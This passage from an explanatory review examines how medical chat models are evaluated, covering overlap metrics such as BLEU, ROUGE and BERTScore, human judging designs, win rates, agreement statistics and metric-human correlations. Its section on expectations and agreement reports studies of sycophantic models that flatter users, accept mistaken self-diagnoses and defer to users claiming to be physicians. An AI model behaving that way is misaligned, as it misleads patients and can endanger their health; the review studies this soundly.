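All three metrics scored the dangerous reports higher than the harmless ones. The gap is smallest with BERTScore, mainly because it gives almost everything a high score. Its average was 97.7 for reports with dangerous negation errors, such as "pneumothorax is present" for "no evidence of pneumothorax", and 99.1 for those with dangerous measurement errors. The design exaggerates the contrast between the columns, because the researchers kept most of the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs and cut much of it from the harmless ones. The high scores for dangerous reports are still a realistic problem, since a single wrong word in an otherwise accurate answer can harm a patient.

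Palau and colleagues found a smaller difference, but BERTScore was no better at telling errors from edits that keep the meaning. Reversing negations lowered the score by 6.6%, the same as replacing words with synonyms. Moving a finding to the wrong level of the spine lowered it by 5.3%, while adding headings and duplicated text lowered it by 11.5%. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier tests in which BERTScore stayed high when a sentence was negated.

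BERTScore also often fails to penalise altered numbers and dates, as *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, studied the problem in financial text, where "a 2% revenue increase" and "a 20% revenue increase" have a similarity of 0.97. BERTScore rated "4%" as closer to "40%" than to "3.56%", partly because the software splits "3.56" into separate pieces and partly because "4" and "40" have similar vectors.

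When Huang and colleagues changed a number within one sentence, BERTScore ranked the smallest change above the largest in 83% to 92% of cases. When they compared changes across different sentences, accuracy fell to 48% on their harder set, which is about chance. That comparison is closer to a medical test, where evaluators average scores over many different questions. A version of BERT further trained on financial documents did no better, so a medical version might not handle doses any better either.

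BERTScore has an optional setting that gives more weight to some words than others, but the weights reflect rarity:

weight of a token = −log(share of reference answers that contain it)

With inverse document frequency (idf) weighting turned on, BERTScore gives "not" a weight of 0.69 if it appears in half of the reference answers, and gives a drug name that appears in one answer in a hundred a weight of 4.6. Naming the right drug therefore affects the score more than including or omitting "not" correctly, even though that word can determine whether the patient is told to take the drug.

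BERTScore depends on the reference as much as BLEU does, so sound advice that differs from the reference's still scores lower. It is less sensitive to length, because almost any added word resembles something in the reference, but additional advice can still lower precision.

A further difficulty is that BERTScores tend to bunch together near the top of the scale. In Palau and colleagues' tests, a model called MAIRA-2 began its report on one spine scan with clear lungs and a normal heart, which belong in a report on a chest X-ray. It averaged 89.7 out of 100 on that dataset, while the best model averaged 91.6. Zhang and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores so that zero corresponds to the average for two unrelated sentences:

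rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is that average. If b were 0.85, scores of 0.90 and 0.92 would become 0.33 and 0.47. Rescaling makes differences easier to read but does not change the order of the models, so if answer A scored higher before rescaling, it would still score higher afterward.

### How training moves the scores

Supervised fine-tuning tends to raise overlap scores because it trains the model to reproduce the wording that the metrics count. If the test references come from the same source as the training answers, the model also learns the references' typical length, greetings and stock phrases.

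*When Metrics Disagree* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 consultations written by ChatGPT. On 84 dialogues, BLEU rose from 0.0033 to 0.0216 and ROUGE-1 F1 from 0.18 to 0.22. When GPT-4 rated the answers to 20 questions, the fine-tuned model scored slightly lower on accuracy, helpfulness, relevance and comprehensiveness. Those differences could easily be due to chance, so they do not show that the answers got worse, but there was no sign of an improvement to match the more than sixfold increase in BLEU.

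Style can account for a good part of such gains. In *Magical*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite medical research for lay readers, using three collections that differ in length and in how they simplify. They compared one adapter (a small set of added weights) trained on all three collections with three smaller adapters, one for each collection, that had the same total number of weights. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the separate adapters raised ROUGE-1 from 42.3 to 46.7 on one collection and from 41.0 to 44.9 on another. Larger models mostly improved too. Liao and colleagues conclude that interference between styles outweighed the benefit of more varied training data.

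The effect of preference optimisation on overlap depends on whether the preferred answers resemble the references more than the rejected answers do. If the references are online doctors' replies, training on Bhujel's pairs should tend to raise the score and training on Tsai and Chen's should tend to lower it, although likelihood displacement could cancel the rise.

Extra length also lowers the score. In Tsai and Chen's eardrum example, the rewrite has 83 words and the doctor's reply has 29, so even if the rewrite contained every word of the reply, its ROUGE-1 F1 could be no higher than 0.52. If the references were soothing rewrites instead, the same training could raise the score without changing the medical advice.

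Preference tuning can raise overlap scores. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025), DPO raised BLEU by 84% on nursing notes for heart failure, measured against notes by GPT and experts. *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU as the reward for GRPO, so training reinforces answers that share more wording with the reference. This worked well for general instructions, where BLEU agreed with human choices about as often as strong reward models did. However, the references in that study came from a strong language model and are very different from a hurried reply on a consultation website.

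### Where overlap scores are useful

BLEU and ROUGE take so little computation that a developer can run them on thousands of answers after every stage of training. The same texts and settings always give the same score, whereas two physicians may disagree about an answer. The settings need to be reported because they can change the score. For example, many ROUGE programs can reduce words to their stems, so that "take" matches "taking", and this alone raises answer B's ROUGE-1 F1 from 0.30 to 0.40.

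The metrics make more sense when few wordings are acceptable. *MEDEC* (2024), which tests error correction in clinical notes, includes ROUGE-1 and BERTScore because earlier work found that they correlate well with human judgement on clinical text. A corrected sentence usually differs from the original in one or two places, so there is much less room for paraphrase than in a reply to a patient.

In some tasks, resemblance to the reference text is also part of the goal. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) trained models to write case summaries and letters in the style of a German radiation oncology department. Before fine-tuning, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model wrote some text unrelated to the patient, and its ROUGE-1 F1 on ten test summaries was 0.161. After fine-tuning, the score was 0.352 and the summaries were relevant, though they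 still contained some inaccuracies. Hou and colleagues had five physicians rate the letters because of ROUGE's limits with medical content.

A very low score can therefore be a sign that a model has stopped working properly. Palau and colleagues linked near-zero BLEU scores to degenerate output from the weaker models in their tests. For a medical chat model, a sudden drop during supervised fine-tuning is a good reason to check for empty replies, endless repetition or text in the wrong language. The same drop after preference tuning is weaker evidence of a fault, because the preferred answers may have been unlike the references.

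## How physicians and patients judge answers

A human reader can see that "Keep taking ibuprofen" is dangerous advice for someone who reports black stools, a danger that BLEU and ROUGE don't measure. Researchers usually check other scores against human judgement, but its usefulness depends on who the judges are, what they know about the answers and what the researchers ask them to do.

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that panels generally had five or fewer members, most often clinicians from a single specialty. Many studies used five-point scales or scoring schemes the researchers had devised themselves. The studies used many names for what they measured, but these fall into six categories: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Tone and asking for missing information are not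 separate categories.

A panel of physicians from a single specialty works well when the questions are narrow, as when infertility physicians judged Liu and colleagues' models. If a model answers questions from the public, such a panel will often have to judge answers outside its field.

### What the judges know

Judges who know which answers came from a model may rate them differently. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) had physicians rate answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, alongside doctors' replies from the telemedicine site HealthTap. Three physicians who could see the source rated the model's answers lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six others who could not see it rated the two kinds about equally. The label may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups were different people and the first three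 had already graded the model's answers once.

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians first put 25 clinical dilemmas to three AI systems themselves, then rated answers without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. Their median satisfaction was about the same both times. Hiding the source takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it even though its effect varies.

Blinded judges can still use style to guess who wrote an answer. If one answer has 70 words and the other has 270 words with headings, a judge can easily guess which is the forum doctor's. The order of the answers can also affect judgments. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, each physician read all four chatbots' answers to a question in random order. Because each physician judged all four, a strict physician did not put any one chatbot at a disadvantage.

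### Choosing the better answer

In a pairwise design, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks one. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a website where clinicians compare answers to their own questions. The site shows answers from two randomly selected models side by side, without naming the models. The clinician can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 verdicts on 12 models.

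Evaluators can agree on which answer they prefer but disagree on whether an answer contains a factual error. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared 70 pairs of answers about drug treatment, with one answer in each pair by a physician and the other by ChatGPT. Each evaluator preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.94 for preference but only 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error. The beginner found errors in 32 of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39.

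Researchers usually summarize pairwise choices with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer. The win rate depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose model A wins 45 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 30, and 25 are ties. A's win rate is 60% if the researchers drop the ties, 57.5% if they count each tie as half a win, and 45% if they count ties as non-wins. Wu and colleagues appear to use the last method, since eight of the ten models on their leaderboard have win rates below 42%. Win rates from two papers are comparable only if the researchers counted ties the same way.

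A model's win rate also depends on its opponents. Wu and colleagues therefore rank the models with the Bradley-Terry equation, which also links rewards to choices in RLHF. They fit one strength rating per model to all the results together.

Like the rewards in RLHF, a win rate measures only relative quality. A tie between two dangerous answers is scored the same as a tie between two excellent ones unless judges can reject both. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. A model could win 99% of comparisons by being slightly warmer in 99 out of 100 answers, even if the other answer contained a lethal error.

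### How many comparisons are enough

Small samples can produce impressive win rates by luck. To distinguish a true win rate p from 50%, researchers need about this many untied pairs:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a win rate of 60%, the sum in brackets is 1.392, its square is 1.939, and dividing by 0.01 gives 194.

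| True win rate | Untied pairs needed | Total comparisons if a quarter are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,044 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 114 |
| 70% | 47 | 63 |

These numbers apply when every pair comes from a different case. If one case supplies several pairs, or several physicians judge the same pair, the verdicts tend to agree and each adds less information. The required number of verdicts is then multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per case and ρ is the correlation between them. With five verdicts per case and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the requirement rises from 194 verdicts to 427, which takes 86 cases.

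Results for subgroups often fall far short of this. In MedArena, the best model for neurology and neuropsychiatry, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won eight of 13 comparisons, a win rate of 62% with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 86%.

### Rating separate qualities

Separate scales for accuracy, safety, empathy and so on keep the information that a single choice discards. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, developed a general set of scales from 69 publications and three rounds of review by 23 experts. OMNI covers ten qualities:

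- accuracy
- safety
- recognising uncertainty
- completeness
- clear communication
- empathy
- awareness of context
- referencing
- following instructions
- avoiding coerciveness, which includes flattery

The title calls it a rubric, but the ten headings are the same for every question, unlike the question-specific criteria in HealthBench.

An assessor first imagines what an expert would have answered. The assessor then rates each quality on a four-point scale, starting at "strongly disagree" and moving up only if the answer has none of the faults that would keep it at a lower rating. The most serious fault determines the rating, so one dangerous piece of advice keeps the rating low even if the other nine are safe. The scale has no neutral point, but assessors can mark a quality as not applicable.

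In one of four trials, four medical practitioners used the scales on answers to 50 questions from r/AskDocs. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% positive ratings on nine of the ten qualities, and GPT-5 did so on seven. The two models differed significantly only in referencing and empathy, where GPT-5 did worse. A win rate would have shown which model was preferred overall, but not which qualities differed. Physicians' replies on the forum received at least 45% negative ratings on nine qualities, which is another reason to doubt such replies as reference answers.

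Cornelisse and colleagues pooled the ratings when they tested for differences between models, so four verdicts on one answer counted as four separate observations. This makes the differences look more certain than they are. All 15 assessors said they would reuse or recommend the tool, but they were also investigators on the study.

Two assessors gave the same rating 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the trial. When the researchers combined the two positive ratings into one category and the two negative ratings into another, agreement rose to between 59% and 80%. Assessors who disagreed therefore often agreed on whether an answer was good or bad and differed only on how good or bad it was.

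Rating each quality separately does not settle how to combine the ratings into an overall verdict. In a simple average over ten qualities, a high score for politeness would partly offset a low score for a wrong dose. The review of four chatbots avoided this problem by reporting unsafe answers separately. Its 15 physicians marked an answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, such as advice to use sleeping pills as the first treatment for insomnia.

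### How far physicians disagree

Raw agreement can be misleading because judges who guess will sometimes agree. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians each mark 90 of 100 answers as safe and agree on 84 of them. If each had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have been expected to agree on 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each had marked half the answers as safe, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. In the first case, both physicians mark only two of the same answers as unsafe, and unsafe answers matter most. However, kappa can also be low because the sample contains few bad answers. Cornelisse and colleagues used a related statistic, Gwet's AC2, partly because it is less sensitive to this imbalance, and obtained values from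 0.49 to 0.80.

The largest body of evidence on disagreement comes from HealthBench. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each grade records whether one answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. The observed agreement therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

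Most of the variation in grades (81.8%) comes from how a particular physician judged a particular answer on a particular criterion, including any inconsistency in that physician's own grading. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, and differences in how strictly physicians grade account for only 2.4%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

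Few other features predicted disagreement. Disagreement did not differ reliably between any two medical specialties, and answer length made no significant difference. Criteria with more value-laden wording produced slightly more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation. Physicians grading within their own specialty disagreed as often as others, though the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician graded because the data do not record them.

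Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was vague or left out relevant context, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate was 13.4% where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain. Physicians can agree that a good answer should admit uncertainty, even if nobody knows the right treatment. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

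Evaluators could reduce disagreement by adding the patient's age, medicines and history to every question, but a test with only complete questions could not show whether a model asks for the details that real patients leave out. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%, and those about hedging had the lowest, at 19.2%.

Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians grading inconsistently, because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined cases of atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. About 94% of the HealthBench cases had just two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed. A third physician would break such ties, but a two-to-one vote would still be weak evidence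 about a single answer.

### Length, presentation and clarity

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with clinical quality. In MedArena, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. When Wu and colleagues analysed five style features together, length no longer had a significant effect. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first place to third, but most of the ranking changed little.

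Adjusting for answer length can remove real differences in quality. A longer answer may have won because it contained a warning that the shorter one lacked. Clinicians gave reasons for 153 of their choices, and about a third of these mentioned depth and detail, while about a fifth mentioned accuracy. This doesn't show that they cared less about accuracy, because when both answers are correct, detail is one of the few remaining differences between them.

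References are a less reliable guide to quality than they seem. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction did not correlate with whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant.

Lay readers find it even harder to tell good medical advice from bad. Shekar and colleagues used four physicians' grades to sort GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy, then showed answers to lay participants without naming the source. The table gives average ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, except for validity.

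| | Doctors' replies | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers scored higher than the doctors' replies on ease of understanding and about the same on every other measure. Clarity may be part of the reason, since several of the doctors' replies were fragmentary and full of typing errors. Length does not explain the result, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the finding is about the people who read its answers. They were imagining themselves as patients, and someone with the symptoms might read more carefully.

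Patients and physicians can still prefer the same answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, 64.9% of participants preferred the model's answers and 18.5% preferred the physicians'. Physicians in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* also ranked two models' answers above those of other physicians. But physicians' answers won almost every comparison in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*. Whether a model beats doctors therefore depends heavily on which doctors' answers the researchers used.

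The make-up of a lay panel also matters. In the weight-loss study, participants without formal qualifications gave physicians and the model the same average rating for completeness, 4.3. University graduates gave the physicians 3.7 and the model 4.6.

### Expectations and agreement

People may prefer worse advice because it is what they expect from a doctor. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations. Both chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One followed clinical guidelines, while the other recommended a treatment that is common in India but inappropriate: antibiotics for a cold, an antidiarrhoeal medicine for an 18-month-old, or an injection for a tension headache. Most participants preferred the chatbot that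 over-treated.

The researchers then added a short explanation to the guideline-based advice. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. A new group of 100 participants preferred the guideline-based advice more often than the first group had. The participants came from one institution and judged invented cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to patients elsewhere. Preference tuning on pairs labelled by the first group would have taught a model to over-prescribe.

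Agreement with the user can have a similar influence. Models that flatter people or accept their mistaken views are called sycophantic. In tests outside medicine, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested it with a user who kept disputing its answers. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. Participants who discussed policy or worked on emails with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the version told to agree significantly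 higher than the one with no special instructions.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read replies, ranging from critical to extremely flattering, about personal and work conflicts. In most conditions, perceived warmth fell at the two most flattering levels. Together, these studies suggest that people penalize a model for contradicting them more reliably than they reward it for flattering them.

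A sycophantic model might accept a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026), a study of this problem, cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer validated incorrect beliefs more often. Preference pairs that reward a soothing tone, such as Tsai and Chen's, could have the same side effect, and a judge who values warmth might not notice it.

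*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that, in longer exchanges, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. A physician who tests a model with their own questions may therefore get agreement with a mistaken view and then vote for that answer. The rate of sycophantic answers was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors and between 1.8% and 5.5% for other categories, so a panel that reads only a few topics could easily miss the problem.

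### A blinded comparison of clinical AI tools

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The researchers compared two specialised services for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They first used 500 examination questions and 500 HealthBench items, then added 100 real questions from physicians after peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the answers in training. Three physicians from a blinded panel of 12 judged each answer on clinical correctness, clarity, completeness and safety.

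The general models did best on all three tests. On the physicians' questions, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, they scored clearly above the other systems, both on average and on most individual questions. The two clinical services did about as well as Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results.

This design is stronger than most because it uses real questions, concealed sources and three judges per answer. Its main statistical limit is the number of questions. If each question produced one win or loss between two systems, 100 untied results would give 80% power to detect a difference only if one system won about 64% or more of them. A sample of that size could detect a large gap between tiers but not a small difference within one. Adding judges makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't increase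 the number of clinical situations tested.

The four criteria also leave out references, which OpenEvidence supplies and OMNI rates separately. One pediatrician told Spichak that the references were part of why OpenEvidence's answers were better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, expected physicians' overall judgements to favour the general models because they are more fluent and conversational, an advantage that blinding could not remove.

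UpToDate objected that outsiders could not reproduce the sample of questions and that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had earlier sought access to its service to build a competing product. Oermann stood by the results and said that the team had made the required disclosures.

A later preprint with a similar design found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models. Spichak reports that the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Those physicians were also blinded, so the two studies probably disagree more because of the questions, the criteria or the choice of judges.

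## How closely overlap scores follow human judgement

Researchers test an overlap metric by checking whether it ranks answers, or whole models, in the same order as human judges do. They compare rankings because the scores themselves are on unrelated scales, so a BLEU score of 0.05 can't be compared directly with a physician's rating of four out of five.

### Comparing two rankings

Two statistics do most of this work. Spearman's ρ (rho) replaces every score with its rank and measures the correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties,

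ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's τ (tau) looks at every possible pair of items and checks whether both rankings put the same one first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Both statistics equal 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Values near 0 mean the rankings are unrelated.

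Suppose physicians rank five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a metric ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order, so Kendall's τ is 0.6. Because the two coefficients can differ for the same rankings, a Spearman result from one study can't be compared directly with a Kendall result from another. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 80% here.

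### Whole models and single answers

A system-level comparison ranks models by their average scores over many questions. An item-level comparison tests whether the metric scores a good answer higher than a bad one. A metric can do fairly well at the system level but poorly at the item level, because averaging cancels out a lot of random error.

Suppose an answer's score depends partly on how good the model is and partly on luck, such as whether the model happened to choose the doctor's words. If the standard deviation of luck is five times that of quality between models, a single answer's score has a correlation of only 0.20 with the model's quality. Averaging over 100 questions makes the effect of luck ten times smaller and raises the correlation to 0.89, but the metric is still just as bad at judging single answers.

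Averaging over 10,000 questions instead of ten doesn't remove errors that go in the same direction on every question, and it makes the misleading result look more certain. Suppose each reference answer has 70 words. A fine-tuned model writes 80 words, 35 of which match the reference. After preference tuning, it writes 200 words, 50 of which match. The preference-tuned model covers more of the reference, but its ROUGE-1 F1 score falls from 0.47 to 0.37.

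### Ranking 28 systems on questions about a hospital stay

Soni and Demner-Fushman, of the US National Library of Medicine, carried out a large system-level test. They used 100 questions about hospital stays that patients or relatives had posted on public health forums. Each came with an excerpt from a matching hospital note, and a clinician had written an answer of about 75 words based on that excerpt. Twenty-eight AI systems answered every question, producing 2,800 answers. Three medical students from a pool of 26 rated each answer on whether it answered the question, used the evidence in the note, and used general medical knowledge correctly.

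When the clinicians' answers served as references, the metrics ranked the systems reasonably well on whether they answered the question, with a Kendall's τ of 0.56 for BERTScore and 0.44 for ROUGE-1. Assuming no ties, BERTScore put about 78% of the 378 pairs of systems in the same order as the students did, and ROUGE-1 about 72%. BERTScore also did fairly well on the use of general knowledge, with a τ of 0.48.

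The researchers then tried a reference that took less work to produce, made up of the patient's question and the sentences in the note that experts had marked as essential. The τ between BLEU and ratings for answering the question dropped to −0.39, so systems that shared more wording with the note tended to get worse ratings. BERTScore's correlation also turned negative. This happened because the main fault in low-rated answers was that they rephrased the note without addressing what the patient had asked.

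The pattern reversed for use of evidence. BLEU against the note had a τ between 0.31 and 0.44, depending on how the researchers combined the students' ratings. SARI, a text-simplification metric, reached 0.55 to 0.66. An answer that repeats the note uses its evidence even if it doesn't answer the patient's question.

One system's ranking depended heavily on the reference text. It came last of the 28 systems on every overlap metric when scored against the clinicians' answers, with a ROUGE score of 12.7 out of 100. But it came first on every metric except SARI when scored against the note, with a ROUGE score of 52.4, probably because it copied much of the note's text. A developer who had only the note-based scores could have picked this system as the best.

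The human ratings were noisy. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.347 for answering the question, 0.222 for use of evidence and 0.159 for use of knowledge. All three students gave the same rating for answering the question only 40.2% of the time. Uneven labels account for some but not all of the low kappas (82.6% of the ratings for evidence were "yes"). When the researchers merged "partially" with "yes" for answering the question, kappa rose to 0.545, which means that many disagreements were about partial answers.

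Some of the rating rules were also hard to apply. In one example from the students' instructions, an answer says that a patient has viral meningitis. The instructions mark this as contradicting the note, which gives the diagnosis as aseptic meningitis. But the note's discharge advice says that a virus was the likely cause.

The ranking of systems was much more stable than the individual ratings. With one student's rating per answer instead of three, the ranking on how well systems answered the question had a τ of 0.96 with the original ranking. Some of that agreement is automatic because the single ratings are also in the full set. But errors in human ratings average out, as a metric's errors do, so three unreliable ratings on each of 100 cases can produce a usable ranking.

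The raters were students with no independent clinical experience, although a physician reviewed each student's first five ratings. Practising clinicians might have ranked the systems differently. The students also didn't rate urgency, tone or potential harm, so the τ of 0.56 doesn't measure how well BERTScore ranks systems by safety.

Two features of the study made it easier for the metrics to match human judgement than it would be with most chat models. Every system had to keep its answers under 75 words, about the length of the clinicians' answers, so differences in length could not distort the scores much. The systems also varied widely in quality, scoring between 20.2% and 62.3% on the accuracy of their citations to the note. The versions of a model before and after preference tuning may differ much less in quality than these systems did, and much more in length.

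### Single answers to patients' questions

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested item-level agreement on four collections of patient questions. In two of them, one on skin conditions and the other on wounds, most questions came with photographs and had two or more reference answers from medical professionals. The third, LiveQA, contains questions that the public sent to the US National Institutes of Health. The fourth contains Chinese online consultations from MedDialog, each with one question and one doctor's reply.

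In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases. Three specialists rated the accuracy of answers from seven models without knowing which model had written them. The specialists agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.85) and rated GPT-4's answers highest, so the researchers used those as references and tested the metrics on the other six models' 150 answers.

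The table shows Spearman's ρ between each metric and the human ratings of single answers. For questions with several references, the BERTScore is for the closest match.

| Questions | What the raters judged | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions (English) | Overall quality | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Wounds (English) | Overall quality | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| LiveQA | Overall quality | 0.20 | 0.48 |
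| MedDialog (Chinese) | Consistency with the doctor's reply | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Rare lymphatic diseases | Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.41 |

All of these correlations are positive, so the metrics reflect quality to some extent, but the correlations are too weak for the metrics to be relied on to judge a single answer. Even at the highest correlation, 0.48, BERTScore's ranking accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the raters' ranking. ROUGE-1's correlation was only 0.05 for both skin conditions and wounds, even though these questions had several reference answers.

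The MedDialog result is the most relevant to chat models trained on online consultations and the most favourable to the metrics. Yim and colleagues asked the rater, who had been to medical school in China but was not practising, whether each answer was consistent with the doctor's reply. The rater and the metrics therefore used the same reference. If the doctor was wrong, a model that repeated the mistake could score well with both.

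The researchers also used each metric to call a win, a loss or a tie between two systems. On MedDialog, BERTScore matched the rater's call only 23% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three outcomes at random. The tie rule is probably a large part of the reason. A difference of less than 0.05 counted as a tie, and BERTScores are usually so close together that many real differences would fall below it.

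The references in the rare-disease study were also unusually favourable to overlap metrics. They were GPT-4's answers, which averaged 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy and were probably closer in style to the other models' answers than a doctor's short reply would be. Still, BLEU's correlation with the specialists' ratings was only 0.36. Good references evidently don't make overlap scores follow human judgement closely when a question has many acceptable answers.

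Zhao and colleagues report that the metrics' rankings of the six models did not match the specialists' either. For example, several metrics gave a fairly high score to DeepSeek-R1-8B, the model with the lowest accuracy. ROUGE-L partly agreed with the specialists. Its rounded averages put 11 of the 15 pairs of models in the specialists' order and three in the opposite order, with one tie, which gives a τ of about 0.53. That is close to BERTScore's 0.56 for answering the question in the hospital study, but with only six models, the agreement could easily be due to chance.

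### Clinical summaries and the meaning of 0.2

Older evidence comes from summaries written for clinicians. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) had ten physicians compare GPT-4's summaries of radiology reports, hospital progress notes and long patient questions with summaries by human experts. The model had to shorten the patient questions, not answer them. The correlations between the overlap metrics and the physicians' preferences were only about 0.2.

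The metrics measured how similar GPT-4's summary was to the expert's, while the physicians said which of the two was better and by how much. Two identical summaries would get the highest possible overlap score and a preference of zero, so the researchers ignored which summary the physicians preferred and used only the strength of the preference. A correlation of 0.2 means that physicians had slightly stronger preferences when the two summaries were less alike. It doesn't show whether summaries with higher overlap were better.

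Physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of comparisons and the expert's in 19%, and rated them equal in the remaining 45%. The expert's summary was also the reference for the overlap scores, so in more than a third of comparisons a model could have raised its score by writing more like the summary that physicians liked less.

### Dental CT reports, where overlap does better

Overlap scores followed expert judgement more closely in a study of reports on three-dimensional dental scans. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 7,108 scans and reports from one dental hospital. They compared its reports on other scans with those of novice, intermediate and senior radiologists. Expert radiologists ranked the four reports on each of 300 scans, and specialist dentists did the same for 100 of those scans.

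In this study, reports with higher overlap scores tended to be ranked better. The correlations are negative because rank 1 was the best and rank 4 the worst. Spearman's ρ between the overlap metrics and the ranks was −0.34 to −0.39 for the radiologists and −0.53 to −0.56 for the dentists. Reports with higher overlap also tended to leave out fewer findings (−0.45 to −0.48) and contain fewer incorrect ones (−0.32 to −0.36).

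Overlap metrics suit dental reports because there are far fewer good ways to report an impacted wisdom tooth than to answer a worried patient. Dental reports use a standard vocabulary and number the teeth, and the hospital's reports tend to open with the same sentence about the sinuses, jaws and teeth. A report that omits an impacted tooth will also lack the words that describe it.

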